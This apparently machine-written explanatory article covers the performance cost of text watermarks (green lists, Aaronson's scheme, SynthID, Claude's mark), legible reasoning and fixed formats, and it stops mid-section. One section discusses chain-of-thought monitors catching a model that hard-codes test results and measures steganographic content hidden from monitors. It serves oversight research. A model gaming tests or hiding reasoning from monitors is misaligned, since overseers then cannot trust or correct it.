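# The performance cost of making AI outputs auditable and traceable

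## What auditing and tracing ask of a model, and how the cost is counted

Lawmakers, customers and safety researchers want text produced by artificial intelligence (AI) to be traceable and auditable. Text is traceable if people can establish which model wrote it, and perhaps for which user. It is auditable if they can check how the model reached it. Developers have three main ways to provide this. They can hide a statistical pattern, known as a watermark, in the choice of words, train the model to reason in writing that a person or another program can follow, or make it answer in a fixed format that software can check. Each method restricts what the model may write, so the model may write worse or more slowly, or give the same answer every time, though how much it loses is disputed.

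Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark what their models generate, using methods that are "sufficiently reliable, interoperable, effective and robust" as far as that is technically feasible. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the code of practice accompanying it at the time explained how those words apply to text. Companies have started marking outputs anyway, and *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a watermarking paper from Meta, lists examples in Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, and at OpenAI.

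### How a model chooses its words

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each position, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which often contains more than 100,000 tokens. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, known as the next-token distribution. A sampling program draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then computes a new distribution for the next position. Engineers can sharpen or flatten the distribution by dividing the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers. Most text watermarks replace the ordinary random numbers used in the draw with numbers computed from a secret key.

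Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

in bits if the logarithm has base 2, and in nats if it is natural (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Suppose a model has written "The meeting is on" and gives Monday and Tuesday a probability of one half each. The entropy is 1 bit, the same as for the toss of a fair coin. At 90% Monday and 10% Tuesday it is 0.47 bits. If Monday is certain the entropy is zero, and the draw leaves no room for a key or anything else to influence the outcome.

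Most tokens leave a model little choice. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had the model Qwen3-8B work through competition mathematics problems and computed the entropy at more than a million positions. Entropy was below 0.01 nats at about half of the positions and above 0.672 at only a fifth (a fair coin toss is 0.69). The near-certain tokens were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas. The uncertain ones were words such as "however", "suppose" and "because", where the argument could go more than one way.

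Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far one distribution lies from another. If Q is the model's own distribution and P is the one that a restricted sampler uses,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P log (P/Q)

with the sum running over all tokens. It is zero when the two agree, and infinite if P ever picks a token to which Q gives no chance at all. Take the meeting again. Q gives each day one half, and a restriction shifts the odds to 75% Monday and 25% Tuesday. Then KL is 0.75 × log₂ 1.5 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.5, or about 0.19 bits.

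*SIMPLEMARK* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains KL as excess log-loss, which is the original model's average log-loss on text drawn from the restricted distribution, minus the entropy of that distribution. In the example, the original model gave both days a probability of one half, so its log-loss is 1 bit per answer on the new text as well as the old. An evaluator who checked only perplexity, the exponential of average log-loss, would therefore see no change. But the entropy of the output has fallen from 1 bit to 0.81, and the missing 0.19 is the KL. No single answer reveals the loss, which shows only over many answers, when three meetings in four fall on a Monday.

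A simpler measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Here it is 0.25. It is the greatest advantage any test can have in telling which of the two distributions a single sample came from.

### Tracing and auditing are different questions

Tracing means establishing where an output came from. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*, split it into four tasks: deciding whether a machine wrote a text (detection), identifying which of many users had it written (attribution), reading a hidden payload (extraction), and finding which part of a text carries the mark (localisation). They trace the idea to the paper mills of Fabriano, where around 1282 papermakers began sewing a figure of twisted wire onto the mould so that the finished sheet showed the maker's sign when held to the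 light. A mark of this kind identifies only the maker. *Provenance, Not Proof*, a United Nations University article about Anthropic's watermark, makes this point in its title, since Claude's false statements carry the mark as well as its true ones.

Auditing means examining how a model reached its answer. Many current models write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, usually another language model, can read this trace for signs of misconduct, such as a plan to pass a programming test by hard-coding the expected results. Legibility is how easily a person or a weaker model can follow and check a text. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict the model's behaviour from its trace. A perfectly legible reasoning trace can still be useless for tracing an output to its source, because anyone can copy the trace.

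Fixed formats are a more modest aid to auditing. A developer may require every answer in JSON, a notation for labelled fields, with one field for the conclusion and another for the document that supports it. Software can then reject an answer with a missing field, or look up the document. An answer with every field filled in can still be false.

### The information-hiding model

The mathematics for weighing such restrictions predates language models and comes from the study of hidden messages. In 1984 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed the prisoners' problem. Alice and Bob, in separate cells, may exchange letters, but the warden, Willie, reads them all and stops the exchange if he suspects a hidden message. Encryption would hide only what a secret message says, so they need steganography, which hides the fact that there is a message. In some versions of the problem, Willie can also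 alter the letters to disrupt any hidden message.

O'Sullivan, Moulin and Ettinger (1998), in *Information theoretic analysis of steganography*, turned this into a game between a hider and an attacker, and Moulin and O'Sullivan (2003), in *Information-theoretic analysis of information hiding*, worked out the general theory. It has these parts:

- a host signal, such as a picture, a recording or a text, which would exist without any hiding;
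- a message to put into it;
- a key, which the sender and the receiver share;
- an encoder, which turns host, message and key into a new version that may differ from the host by at most a distortion D₁;
- an attacker, who may damage the new version by at most a further distortion D₂;
- a decoder, which has the key and tries to recover the message.

If the watermark's only message is "this is marked", the decoder is a detector. The attacker must also be limited in how much they can change the text, because anyone can remove a watermark by making the text useless.

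Moulin and O'Sullivan define the hiding capacity as the highest rate of reliable communication that the hider can secure against the best attack within D₂. More distortion for the hider raises it, and more for the attacker lowers it. Without the attacker the problem fits on one line:

maximise the signal that the decoder can recover, subject to distortion ≤ D

In this sense, a restriction has a budget. They also showed that many existing systems operated far below capacity, so when a scheme does a lot of damage for little signal, the scheme itself may be the cause.

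The classical theory measures distortion as the distance between two objects, the original picture and the altered one. Christian Cachin's model of steganography instead compares two distributions, the innocent letters a sender might have written and the letters that carry a hidden message. A system is ε-secure if the KL divergence between the two is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero, in which case no statistical test can tell them apart. Cachin meant this as a definition of secrecy, but it also works as a guarantee of quality, because a reader's opinion of a text is itself a test. If no test can separate marked from unmarked letters, readers cannot on average prefer the unmarked ones.

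In *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, Wang and Moulin (2007) asked how much requiring perfect security reduces capacity. The requirement can never increase capacity, but they found a class of cases in which it doesn't reduce it either. The simplest case is hiding a message in a string of fair coin tosses. Suppose Alice replaces one toss in ten with a bit of an encrypted message. Encrypted bits look like coin tosses, so the new string has exactly the same distribution as the old one, and only Bob, who has the key, can tell that it contains a message. Wang and Moulin also warn against Cachin's looser definition for long sequences, which requires the KL divergence per symbol to shrink towards zero. The total divergence can still grow without limit, in which case an observer will eventually detect the message. Divergence adds up in text too, so 0.001 bits per token becomes 1 bit over a thousand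 tokens and a thousand bits over a million.

### What changes when the host is a language model

Wang and Moulin mention that if Alice could choose her cover text freely, she would need no host, because she could generate letters with the right distribution. They dismiss this as highly impractical because real texts have distributions too complicated to sample from. A language model is built to do this sampling, and it computes the probability of every possible next token at each step. The encoder can therefore influence which tokens are drawn instead of altering a finished text.

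In *Fundamental Trade-Offs in Multi-Bit Watermarking of Stochastic Processes*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate the problem as choosing a watermark and a detector together to minimise the detector's errors under two constraints. The false-positive rate, which is the share of unmarked texts wrongly reported as marked, must stay at or below α. The distribution of the marked text must also stay within a distance d of the model's own, measured by KL, total variation or another divergence. At d = 0 the watermark is distortion-free.

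That specification leaves open which distributions to compare. He and colleagues compare distributions over whole texts, because they hold that quality belongs to a sequence rather than to its individual words. Kim and colleagues set a limit at every token. Li and colleagues describe two ways to limit the damage. One allows a small KL divergence at every position, and the other allows changes of any size but only at a few positions.

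The most important choice in measuring distortion is whether to compare the model's distribution with the output under one particular key or with the average over all the keys the provider might have drawn. The usual definition of "distortion-free" uses the average. Li and colleagues give a small example of the difference. A model writes two tokens, each 0 or 1, and the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 are equally likely. Under one key the watermark allows only 00 and 11, and under the other only 01 and 10. Averaged over the two keys, all four pairs are still equally likely, so the distortion is zero. Under either key alone, half the pairs can no longer occur, and the KL divergence is 1 bit.

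### How the three demands fit

| Part of the model | Watermark | Legible reasoning | Fixed format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | the text the model would otherwise write | the trace it would write if nobody had to read it | the answer it would give in free prose |
| Message | "marked", or a user's identity | whatever a reader needs to check the answer | none |
| Key | secret, in the detector's hands | none; the reader must manage without one | none; the rules are public |
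| What the designer maximises | detection, or the payload | accuracy on the task | accuracy on the task |
| What the designer holds fixed | distortion of the text | the reader's ability to check | validity of the output |
| Adversary | someone who strips or forges the mark | the model itself, if training rewards concealment | usually none |

Watermarks fit almost without adjustment, as one would expect of a theory that had watermarking among its first applications.

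Legible reasoning has nearly the opposite goal, which is to keep the trace as free as possible of content that helps the model but that its reader cannot decode. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure such content in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. They give the same trace to two agents of similar ability, a receiver who may know the code and a trusted "sentinel" who does not, and measure how much it improves each one's performance. The difference is the steganographic gap. Suppose both agents solve 40% of a set of problems unaided, and that with the trace the receiver solves 70% and the sentinel 50%. The gap is 20 percentage points, which means the sentinel could not use two thirds of the trace's useful content.

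An indirect approach is needed because Cachin's definition does not carry over to reasoning traces. The definition compares a suspect text with a known distribution of innocent ones, and nobody has that distribution for reasoning traces. Collecting innocent traces would require already knowing which ones are innocent. Normal reasoning also varies a good deal between models, and odd wording can be a harmless by-product of training.

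A watermark designer fixes the acceptable damage to the output and maximises the signal, whereas a designer working on reasoning maximises accuracy while keeping the text checkable by a reader to a required standard. The two problems are mathematically similar, since both seek the best available trade-offs between usefulness and checkability. In practice, developers may add the two goals together. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) train models on a reward for the task plus a reward for mutual information between the trace and the answer, which measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the answer.

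Their theory also limits how much reading a trace can improve a monitor's accuracy. If the trace adds I nats of information to the prompt about the behaviour in question, such as cheating, an ideal monitor that reads the trace can be at most √(2I) more accurate than an ideal monitor that sees only the prompt. When I is 0.02 nats, the limit is 20 percentage points. A real monitor falls short of the ideal for two reasons. It may misread the trace and so mispredict what the model will do (the information gap), or it may predict the action correctly but misjudge whether it counts as cheating (the elicitation error). Only the information gap has much to do with legibility.

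A fixed format is the simplest of the three to write down and the least like a hidden message, because it involves no secret. At each step the sampler removes the tokens that would break the format and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If the permitted tokens had a combined probability of A, the KL divergence of that step is −log A. This is 0.32 bits if the model already put 80% of its probability on permitted tokens, and zero if it put all of its probability on them. Formats and watermarks can interfere with each other because both draw on the entropy of the output. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) reports that constrained outputs have much less entropy than open-ended text and are therefore harder to watermark.

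The analogy is weakest at the word "distortion", because KL divergence ignores what tokens mean. Replacing "big" with "large" can add as many bits of KL as replacing a 7 with an 8 in the last line of a calculation, though only the second change matters to the reader. Zero KL rules out any average loss of quality, but a positive KL reveals little about whether quality fell, so quality has to be measured directly. It is uncertain whether requiring readable reasoning lowers or raises quality, since a model that has to explain itself might reason better.

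### The currencies of cost

Developers can pay for these properties in several currencies, and a claim of "no cost" is usually about one or two of them.

The most obvious performance loss is in text quality, which researchers measure by asking people to compare answers or by computing perplexity. Task accuracy, the share of mathematics problems or programming tests the model gets right, can fall even when the prose stays fluent.

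A loss of variety is easier to overlook. Sander and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the key fully determines each token. Detection is then at its strongest, but the same context always produces the same continuation. That is harmless to someone who asks once, but it matters to someone who wants twenty ideas for a title, or who samples many solutions to a problem and keeps the best. Losing variety can also reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that lowering the temperature only at the high-entropy tokens reduced scores on the mathematics problems significantly more than lowering it at all the other tokens.

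The remaining measure is extra computing and the delay it causes. A watermark may need extra calculation for each token. It may also interfere with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation. In this method, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, accepting or replacing them. The speedup depends on how many drafted tokens the large model accepts, so a watermark that makes it reject more of them slows the service down, even if the final text is just as good. Readable reasoning takes more computing either because the traces are longer or because the developer gives up gains in training. InfoQ (2026), a trade publication, reports that Claude's watermark adds no tokens, latency or charge, but this does not cover its effect on quality or variety.

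Some people hold that watermarks have no performance cost, because a distortion-free scheme such as the one in *TextSeal* (2026), the predecessor of *TextSeal2*, leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average over keys and adds no computation. Others hold that the cost is real. Kim and colleagues prove that a mark that changes nothing under any single key can carry no information, and Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) object in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* that watermarks shift probabilities carefully tuned by alignment training, the stage that teaches a model how to behave. A third view is that the cost exists but is too small to matter. The natural evidence for this view is the kind that *TextSeal* also reports, which is 6,000 side-by-side comparisons in five languages with no perceptible difference in quality. People disagree in similar ways about readable reasoning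 and fixed formats. Some of the disagreement is about definitions, especially whether to judge one answer or a thousand, and one key or the average of all. The rest is about measurement: how much entropy a given kind of text has to spare, whether readers notice the loss and benchmarks detect it, how much accuracy a model loses by staying checkable, and whether developers who decline to adopt these methods do so because of the cost or for some other reason.

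## The view that text can be marked at no cost

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta's watermarking team all hold that a provider can mark text without making it worse. A language model already draws its words at random, so the provider can use a secret key to generate the random numbers for that draw without changing the model's probabilities. According to *TextSeal*, this does not reduce the quality of any individual output.

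The argument that marking text doesn't reduce performance applies only to watermarks that leave the model's next-token distribution unchanged. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) distinguishes these schemes, which change only the randomness used to sample from the distribution, from schemes that change the distribution itself.

### The green list, which changes the probabilities

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a sampler that divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before choosing each token. The sampler hashes the previous token, turning it into a random-looking number by a fixed rule, and uses that number to assign tokens to the lists. In the simplest version, it then draws only from the green list. A writer who doesn't know about the lists will use a red token about half the time, so the chance of their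 writing T tokens without a red one is 1 in 2^T. A detector with a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000 can flag a text after 16 green tokens in a row.

The ban can also exclude a word that is nearly certain to come next. "Barack" is almost always followed by "Obama", but if "Obama" is on the red list, the model has to write something else. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore preferred a softer rule that adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token before softmax. This multiplies a green token's weight by e^δ, or about 7.4 when δ is 2, and leaves red tokens available. In one of their samples, with a quarter of the vocabulary on the green list, 28 of 36 tokens were green, when 9 would be expected by chance. The probability of this happening by chance is about 6 in 100 trillion.

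Suppose a model has written "The weather today was cold and" and gives "grey" a probability of 90% and "overcast" 10%. The two words are on opposite lists and δ is 2. If "grey" is green, its weight rises to 6.65 against 0.1 for "overcast", which falls to 1.5%. If "overcast" is green, the weights are 0.74 and 0.9, and "overcast" jumps to 45%. Both cases are equally likely when the lists are the same size, so averaged over keys the rarer word rises from 10% to about 23%. The two don't cancel because the bias can add 35 percentage points to a word that starts at 10% but can take away fewer than 10. (About half the time both words land on the same list and nothing changes, which brings the average over all keys down to about 17%.)

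The distortion depends on how uncertain the model was. If both words start at 50%, the bias pushes one to 88% and the other to 12%, but averaged over many keys each stays at 50%. If "grey" starts at 99.9%, a green "overcast" reaches only 0.7%. The average shift is largest between these extremes, where one word is clearly more likely but another is still plausible. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proved that, averaged over the lists, the original model's log-loss on the marked token is at most 1 + (e^δ − 1)γ times what it was, where γ is the green share of the vocabulary. For δ = 2 and equal lists, this limit is about 4.2. In the example with opposite lists, the loss roughly doubles, from 0.33 to 0.62 nats. They considered the effect on text quality negligible in practice, but it isn't zero, and a provider who wants a stronger mark has to raise δ and accept more distortion.

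### Aaronson's scheme, which changes only the dice

In autumn 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then on leave at OpenAI, devised a way to mark text without any such bias. He never published a paper about it, but it became the starting point for most later schemes that are said not to reduce performance. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, he describes it as replacing some of the entropy in a model's output with the output of a pseudorandom function, which computes numbers from a key. Without the key, nobody can feasibly tell those numbers from truly random ones.

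For each position in the text, the sampler does the following:

1. It takes the model's probability p for every candidate token, as usual.
2. It feeds the key, the last few tokens (the window) and each candidate into the pseudorandom function, which returns a number R between 0 and 1 for that candidate.
3. It picks the candidate with the largest R^(1/p).

The exponent 1/p does the balancing. A number between 0 and 1 shrinks when raised to a high power, so an unlikely token needs an R very close to 1 to win. Here are three candidates with made-up values of R:

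| Token | p | R | R^(1/p) | −ln R ÷ p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.315 | 1.16 |
| overcast | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.475 | 0.74 |
| dull | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.000006 | 12.04 |

"Overcast" is chosen, although the model gave "grey" a higher probability. With other keys or windows the numbers would differ, and "grey" would be chosen six times in ten.

The proof is short, and the last column of the table is the way into it. Picking the largest R^(1/p) is the same as picking the smallest T = −ln R ÷ p. Sander and colleagues describe this as a race in which each token has a finishing time T and the first to finish goes into the text. If R is uniform between 0 and 1, −ln R exceeds t exactly when R is below e^(−t), which has probability e^(−t). So T exceeds t with probability e^(−pt). Now take one token, v. The chance that v finishes within a tiny interval dt after time t is p_v e^(−p_v t) dt,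 and the chance that every other token is still running is the product of their terms e^(−p_u t). Multiply these together, and because all the probabilities sum to 1 the exponents sum to −t:

P(v wins at time t) = p_v e^(−t) dt

The integral of e^(−t) from zero to infinity is 1, so the chance that v wins at some point is p_v. This holds for any list of probabilities. When the probabilities are 90% and 10%, "overcast" wins for 10% of keys, whereas the green list gave it 23%.

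The detector recomputes R for each token in the text and gives the token a detection score of −ln(1 − R). "Overcast" had R = 0.8, so it scores 1.61. In unmarked text, R is unrelated to the choice of word, and the scores average 1. A single score of 1.61 doesn't show that text is marked, because an unmarked token scores at least that high a fifth of the time. But marked text contains many tokens that were chosen partly because their R was high, so its total score tends to be higher than that of unmarked text. *TextSeal* gives the distribution of the chosen token's R, which implies that a token with probability one half scores 1.5 on average when it is chosen. A token with probability 1 scores 1 on average, the same as in unmarked text.

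The detector needs neither the model nor the prompt. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, a reader asked Aaronson how detection could work on an answer pasted onto a blog without the question, since the model's probabilities depended on the question. Aaronson replied that this was the main technical problem his scheme solved. The values of R depend only on the key and the preceding few tokens, and those tokens are still in the blog post.

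A text can have exactly the distribution of unmarked text and still be recognisable as marked. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues raise this puzzle in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* and answer that the mark is a correlation between the text and the key, so detecting it requires both. They conclude that providers could adopt watermarking as a standard "at little cost".

The guarantee is an average over keys, though a provider may use a single key for months. In ordinary use, one key is enough because each new window of preceding words gives fresh values of R. A user who reads thousands of sentences from a model with one fixed key will find "grey" and "overcast" in about the usual proportions. The green list also changes with the preceding word, but it raises the average frequency of "overcast", so the surplus would become clearer as the user read more.

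### Tournament sampling

Google DeepMind's watermark, SynthID-Text, achieves the same result with a different method. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how it chooses each token by a knockout tournament. For each round, the key and the last four tokens determine a g-value of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The sampler draws candidates from the model's distribution, with repeats allowed, and pairs them at random. In each pair, the token with the higher g-value for that round advances, and a coin toss settles ties.

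A three-round tournament needs eight candidates. Suppose the sampler draws "grey" five times, "overcast" twice and "dull" once, and the g-values for the three rounds are 0, 1, 0 for "grey"; 1, 0, 1 for "overcast"; and 1, 0, 0 for "dull". In round one, one pair is "grey" against "grey", so a "grey" advances. The other three pairs each match a "grey" with an "overcast" or a "dull", and "grey" loses all three, 0 to 1. That leaves one "grey", two "overcasts" and one "dull". In round two, "grey" beats one "overcast", and the other "overcast" ties with "dull" and wins the random tie-break. In the final, "overcast" beats "grey". The detector later averages the g-values of all the tokens in the text. The g-values of "overcast" average two thirds here, compared with one half for unmarked text.

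The reason this leaves the probabilities alone is visible in a single round. If p(x) is the model's probability for token x, and ḡ is the average g-value of all tokens weighted by their probabilities, then x comes out of the round with probability

p(x) × (1 + g(x) − ḡ)

Averaged over keys, g(x) and ḡ both equal one half, so they cancel and leave p(x). In the earlier example, "grey" has a probability of 90% and "overcast" 10%. A key that gives "overcast" a g-value of 1 and "grey" a 0 raises "overcast" to 19%. The reverse lowers it to 1%, and if both words have the same g-value it stays at 10%. The four cases are equally likely, so the average is 10%. A second round starts from the probabilities left by the first and uses fresh g-values, so the same cancellation occurs. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the general theorem, which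 covers any number of rounds and any distribution of g-values.

The watermark keeps the model's distribution only when each match has exactly two competitors. With three, a single round raises the probability of "overcast" from 10% to 11.8% on average, because a rare token with a high g-value has three chances to enter the match and needs only one. Dathathri and colleagues offer this as a separate "distortionary" setting, which gives a stronger mark and some loss of quality. The same product name can therefore refer to a watermark that keeps the model's distribution or to one that doesn't, depending on the number of competitors configured. Gemini uses the two-competitor version.

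Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Running every match would require drawing more than a billion candidates for each word, but software can instead apply the formula above to the whole list of probabilities once per round. Each round uses up some of the entropy, so later rounds add less evidence than earlier ones. The outcome of a tournament is still partly random because the candidates are drawn at random, whereas in Aaronson's scheme the key and the window fully determine the word.

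### How Anthropic explains the mark in Claude

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text and that only the source of the randomness changes. It compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi, starting at an arbitrary place, instead of rolling a die. The game is the same for the players, but someone who knows pi and has a record of the moves can later work out where the numbers came from. Claude may still write "overcast" in one sentence and "grey" in the next, and the watermark will not make it write "nubilous", an obscure synonym that it would hardly ever use.

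SynthID-Text fits this description. It works on the distribution that remains after the developer has set the temperature and removed the least likely words, so its tournament cannot select a word that the sampler has already excluded.

Anthropic also says that the watermark does not affect words where there is only one right choice, such as "4" after "2 + 2 =" or "Mathematica" after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". Code has less of the mark than prose because so much of it must be exact, and the mark may survive mainly in comments and other places where the wording is free. If Claude only corrects the punctuation in someone's essay, nearly all the words are the author's, and Claude may have made too few choices for the mark to be detectable. A translation carries the mark throughout, since Claude chooses every word.

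The system doesn't need a separate part to identify important words and switch the watermark off for them. If "4" has a probability of 1, every candidate in the tournament is "4", so "4" wins whatever its g-values are. In Aaronson's scheme, "4" is likewise the only token that can be chosen. When a commenter on his blog joked that a watermark would turn 2 + 2 = 4 into 2 + 2 = 5, Aaronson answered that there was almost no entropy at that point for a watermark to use.

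But a word is forced only if the model gives it nearly all the probability. Anthropic describes the watermark as using decisions where either word would be equally good, but the sampler uses only probabilities, which don't show this. Suppose a model gives the correct year of a battle a 60% probability and a wrong year 40%. The watermark acts on that choice just as it does on "grey" and "overcast", and under some keys it will select the wrong year. The theorem guarantees that this happens 40% of the time, as it would without a watermark. The watermark therefore doesn't change how common factual errors are, although a particular reader may get an error that ordinary sampling would have avoided, or avoid one that it would have produced.

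The technology blogger John Gruber attacked Anthropic's plan as a perversion of writing. He thought it highly unlikely that anyone could put a detectable signal into the choice of words without affecting the meaning. Aaronson replied that Gruber had misunderstood how models produce text. He said the sampler takes one point from "a cloud of probabilities", so there is no original document for the watermark to damage, and pseudorandom choices look the same to the user as random ones. Another commenter on the post was more charitable, pointing out that Gruber had linked to a page that demonstrated watermarking with red and green lists, and that his complaint would have been partly justified for that method.

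Aaronson's summary is that nearly every output was already one of exponentially many possibilities, "all of them about equally good", which leaves plenty of room to steer. This argument is weaker than the theorem, because for some prompts, such as the one about the battle, the possible outputs are far from equally good. The distortion-free property still holds for those prompts, because it keeps good and bad outputs in their original proportions, whether or not anyone can tell them apart.

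By late 2026 the watermark covered many Claude models, from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* repeats that the watermark doesn't change the text's meaning, quality or readability. The page adds that six of the older models may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes the temperature or the cut-off for unlikely words. Neither this page nor Anthropic's August announcement gives the settings Claude uses in production. The statement that only the randomness changes implies two competitors per match, but outsiders can't confirm this from either document or tell which of several distortion-free guarantees applies.

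### One token, one answer, or every answer

Researchers have used "distortion-free" for several guarantees. Kuditipudi and colleagues wrote that Aaronson's scheme, like the green list, systematically biases a model's output, and that for some prompts readers can plainly see the bias. *TextSeal* calls the same scheme distortion-free, but it is referring to a different unit of text.

In *TextSeal*, the no-cost claim is about single tokens. Given the words so far, each possible next token keeps its probability when averaged over keys. The race and the tournament both satisfy this. If no window occurs twice in an answer, every position gets fresh numbers, and the whole answer also keeps the distribution it would have without the mark.

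Aaronson's scheme makes text less varied when a window repeats. Suppose a poem returns to the line "and the sky was", and each time the model gives "grey" and "blue" a probability of one half each as the next word. Without a watermark, the first two refrains end in the same word half the time. With the watermark, they always do, because both have the same four-word window, so the pseudorandom function returns the same values of R and the scheme picks the same word. Averaged over keys, each word still appears half the time in each place, so the single-token guarantee holds, but two of the four possible pairs can no longer occur. The repeated word also becomes part of the next window, which may then repeat as well, and the text can fall into a loop.

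The single-token promise therefore means only that no word gets an unfair advantage at any one position, and it does not cover a long answer with recurring phrases. *TextSeal*'s main evaluations relied on this promise, on the grounds that windows of three or more tokens rarely repeat. In the paper on its successor, Sander and colleagues say that windows repeat often in code and long reasoning traces, which make up a large part of current use of these models.

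The stronger guarantee is that, averaged over keys, every complete response has the same probability as it would from the unmarked model. Dathathri and colleagues achieve this with repeated context masking. The sampler keeps a list of the windows it has already used in the current answer, and when one comes up again, it draws the next token with ordinary random numbers. The poem's second refrain can then end differently, but tokens drawn this way carry no mark. Sander and colleagues describe an alternative from a scheme called AutoMark, which resumes the earlier race from where the losing tokens stood. Their remaining distances are as random as new ones, so the later token can also carry the mark.

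Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the problem by not using windows. They prepare a long secret list of random numbers and work through it as the model writes, starting from a random place, so a recurring phrase is paired with different numbers each time. Without the starting place, the detector has to try every possible one. The output is exactly distortion-free until the list runs out, and they suggest making the list at least as long as the longest text the model can handle at once.

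Under the whole-answer guarantee, someone who asks one question and reads one answer gets a fair draw from the model's own distribution. Marking the text therefore doesn't change the answer's expected accuracy, tone or length, or anything else that can be measured on a single response. Gemini's version of SynthID-Text offers this guarantee.

The guarantee for a single answer does not cover what happens when the user asks again. Aaronson's scheme gives the same continuation every time the key and the preceding words are the same. Kuditipudi's list allows only as many different answers to a prompt as it has starting places, so a list of 256 entries allows at most 256. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that their chosen setting somewhat reduces variety between responses. Under their masking rule, the sampler stores the windows from the last K responses, and the guarantee holds for K answers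 together. They mostly used K = 1. A larger K extends the guarantee to more answers, but it leaves more tokens unmarked and requires the provider to keep a record of past windows and search it at every step.

Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir set a higher standard, which they call undetectability. A watermark is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the marked model from the unmarked one, even after sending as many prompts as it likes, repeating them, and comparing all the answers. The definition covers only efficient algorithms because one with unlimited computing power could try every key. Aaronson credits the three with bringing true cryptographic indistinguishability to his idea.

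If a watermark is undetectable, readers cannot on average prefer the unmarked text, however many answers they judge. Cachin's perfect security gives the same guarantee. In *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, Wang and Shang (2025) show that undetectable schemes are also distortion-free, but that a distortion-free scheme can still be detectable. They count Aaronson's method and many others as detectable. An outsider can detect Aaronson's by repeating a prompt and noticing that the answer never changes. Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe how an attacker could uncover their own green lists by collecting a large amount of output and tabulating which words follow which.

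An undetectable mark may not survive users' edits to the text. Wang and Shang judge that none of the earlier undetectable schemes is practical. The one by Christ, Gunn and Zamir does not withstand edits, and another requires the vocabulary to grow with the length of the key, which real vocabularies don't do. Wang and Shang propose two schemes of their own. The first is provably undetectable under a cryptographic assumption. The second, which they tested on two language models, is fast and gives more varied answers than Kuditipudi's, but it lacks that proof.

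## The view that every mark takes something from the text

Critics of the view that watermarking need not harm performance accept that a distortion-free watermark leaves a model's probabilities unchanged on average over keys. They object that a provider uses one key at a time, so readers never see that average. If the critics are right, these schemes protect the single answer only by making repeated answers less varied, slowing the service or weakening the watermark's signal.

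### Evidence comes out of entropy

Suppose a model has written "The weather today was cold and" and gives "grey" and "overcast" a probability of one half each, so the choice has 1 bit of entropy. One watermark key changes the odds to 70/30 in favour of "grey", and another, equally likely key changes them to 30/70. The average over the two keys is still 50/50, so the watermark counts as distortion-free. But either key removes 0.12 bits of entropy from the choice, leaving 0.88.

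In general,

entropy removed = H(token) − H(token, given the key)

where the last term is an average over keys. This difference is the mutual information between the key and the token. It is zero only if the token doesn't depend on the key, and then a detector has nothing to find.

The detector's evidence comes from the same 0.12 bits. A detector with the key can check whether the text contains the favoured word, which appears 70% of the time in marked text and 50% in unmarked text. The favoured word is 1.4 times as likely in marked text, so it counts as log₂ 1.4, or 0.49 bits, of evidence for the mark. The other word is 0.6 times as likely and counts as 0.74 bits against it. Over marked text, the evidence averages 0.7 × 0.49 − 0.3 × 0.74 = 0.12 bits per choice, so a detector needs about 84 such choices to reach odds of a thousand to one.

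Sander and colleagues prove that no distortion-free scheme can beat this exchange rate, in a result they title "No free evidence". It covers schemes that give every candidate token its own keyed random number, with a detector that looks up the number of the token in the text. In unmarked text that number is an ordinary random draw, and in marked text it tends to be high. The KL divergence between the two distributions is the average evidence per token, and

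evidence per token ≤ entropy removed per token

with equality only when both are zero. The proof is brief. Take all the keyed numbers at one position together with the chosen token. The KL divergence between their joint distribution in marked text and the one they would have if they were unrelated is their mutual information, which is the entropy removed. The detector looks at only one of the numbers, and discarding data can never increase a KL divergence.

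The detector in the 70/30 example gets the full 0.12 bits because it has both candidate words and their probabilities. Real detectors usually have neither. In Aaronson's scheme, the key fully determines the word, so a 50/50 choice loses its whole bit of entropy. The chosen word's number is the larger of two random numbers, which gives the detector an average of ln 2 − ½ nats, or 0.28 bits, of evidence. The other 0.72 bits of randomness are lost without helping detection.

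### How textGrain sets a budget

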